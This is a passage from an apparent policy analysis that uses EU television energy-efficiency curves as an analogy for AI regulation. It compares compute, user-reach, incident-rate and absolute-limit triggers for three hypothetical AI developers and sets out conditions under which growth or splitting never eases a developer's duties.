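The last column shows the reward for growth. Making a 43-inch television slightly larger helps it comply if each added square decimetre uses less than 0.94 watts. For a 120-inch television, each added square decimetre must use less than 0.15 watts. The curve reduces the reward as screens get larger, but only slightly at the sizes most people buy.

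The Commission replaced the straight line largely because it no longer fitted the market. Its explanatory notes, *Possible Ecodesign and Energy Labelling requirements for electronic displays*, report that by 2014 the largest televisions had improved so much that the line was far too easy for them to meet. Some manufacturers objected that the proposed curve was too strict for screens above 85 inches, and the Commission relaxed it. The 2014 draft curve, quoted by the appliance-efficiency group CLASP (2021), would have been nine-tenths of the way to its ceiling at about 96 inches. The final curve reaches that point at about 116 inches.

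The regulation required a review of the balance between larger and smaller products, and the Commission opened a consultation on the display rules in November 2024. Coolproducts, a coalition of environmental groups, complained in its *Feedback to Public Consultation* (2025) that the rules still varied in strictness with screen size and resolution and tended to favour technologies that use more power. It also found that makers of 8K televisions were meeting the limit by lowering the default brightness, which viewers will probably turn back up. AI developers could game capability tests in a similar way.

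### Five designs for three developers

The table applies five designs to Fir, Hazel and Juniper. The rate standard allows 0.1 serious incidents per million tasks, and the absolute limit is 50 a month for each company. The any-of trigger uses the three thresholds above, with each measure added up across a company's models and affiliates. A company that meets any one threshold must test, report incidents and protect the model.

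| Design | Who is covered or must improve | Who gains by growing | Who gains by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for each model | Fir | Nobody | Fir, with four models of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reach threshold of 50 million users for each model | Hazel | Nobody | Hazel, with five versions of its model |
| Incident rate alone | Fir must prevent 4 incidents; the others pass | Fir; Hazel and Juniper get room for more incidents | Nobody |
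| Incident rate plus absolute limit | Fir must prevent 4, Hazel 150 and Juniper 10 | Fir | Hazel and Juniper, if each subsidiary has its own limit |
| Any-of trigger with duties that never ease as size grows | All three | Nobody | Nobody |

Under the rate standard alone, the developer with the fewest incidents is the only one that fails. It can comply by adding 40 million harmless tasks or by merging with Hazel, since together they would have 206 incidents and an allowance of 402.

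Adding an absolute limit makes Hazel and Juniper improve too, but doesn't stop Fir from padding its task count. The limit of 50 incidents takes effect only above 500 million tasks a month, so below that each added task still raises the allowance. A progressive curve for incidents would have the same weakness for smaller developers. Hazel could also split into four subsidiaries with 50 incidents each, so the limit has to apply to the whole group.

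The any-of trigger doesn't limit harm, so Hazel could keep causing 200 incidents a month. The law could add the absolute limit of 50 incidents for each group without rewarding growth. Hazel would then have to prevent 150 incidents a month.

But an absolute limit for each company doesn't limit the number of companies. Fir has six times as many incidents per task as Hazel. If 24 companies with Fir's incident rate divided Hazel's 4 billion tasks equally, each would stay within 50 incidents a month, but together they would cause 1,200 instead of Hazel's 200. This is a good reason to keep some control on incident rates as well. A regulator could measure the failure rate on a fixed set of comparable tasks, so that a developer can't improve its result by adding easy tasks in ordinary use. Such tests would still miss very rare failures.

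### Conditions and costs

The requirements for a rule that never rewards growth can be written compactly. Let s be any measure of size that a developer controls, D the duties it owes and A the total harm it may cause. With the system's safety held constant, the rule needs

dD/ds ≥ 0 and dA/ds ≤ 0

Growth must never remove a duty or increase the permitted harm. Unlike a rate standard, an absolute limit passes this test. A threshold passes if it is fixed or changes only for reasons outside the developer's control. The law also has to count related models and companies together, so that developers gain nothing by splitting them.

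Duties can still end for reasons other than growth, such as when a developer withdraws a model or shows with good evidence that it poses little danger. If duties never ended, old models would accumulate in the system and take up inspectors' time.

Meeting these conditions requires more reporting, because a regulator would need figures for users and tasks as well as compute. The Joint Research Centre's proposal for counting users would by itself require reports from hundreds of organizations. Juniper's use is entirely internal, so the regulator would have to rely on the company's logs or inspect them.

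Using several triggers also makes it more likely that different laws will cover the same company. In the EU, a developer such as Hazel might have to assess its risks under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Commission enforces the relevant parts of both, so it could accept one assessment for the duties they share. American states would have to agree on a common form to do the same. Overlap can sometimes help, though. Banks with higher national capital surcharges do less window dressing, possibly because a lower global score saves them little capital when a national rule already requires it.

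Developers would also pay compliance costs for some growth that harms nobody. If Hazel's duties cost €0.82 million, as The Future Society estimated for its smallest model, that would be less than half a cent for each of Hazel's 200 million users. A company with 50 million users would pay less than 2 cents for each. The burden would be heavier for a company that crossed a threshold with a free product and little revenue. A regulator could reduce it by requiring only a brief check of low-risk features and reserving full evaluations for changes that give a model new abilities or expose new groups of people to it.
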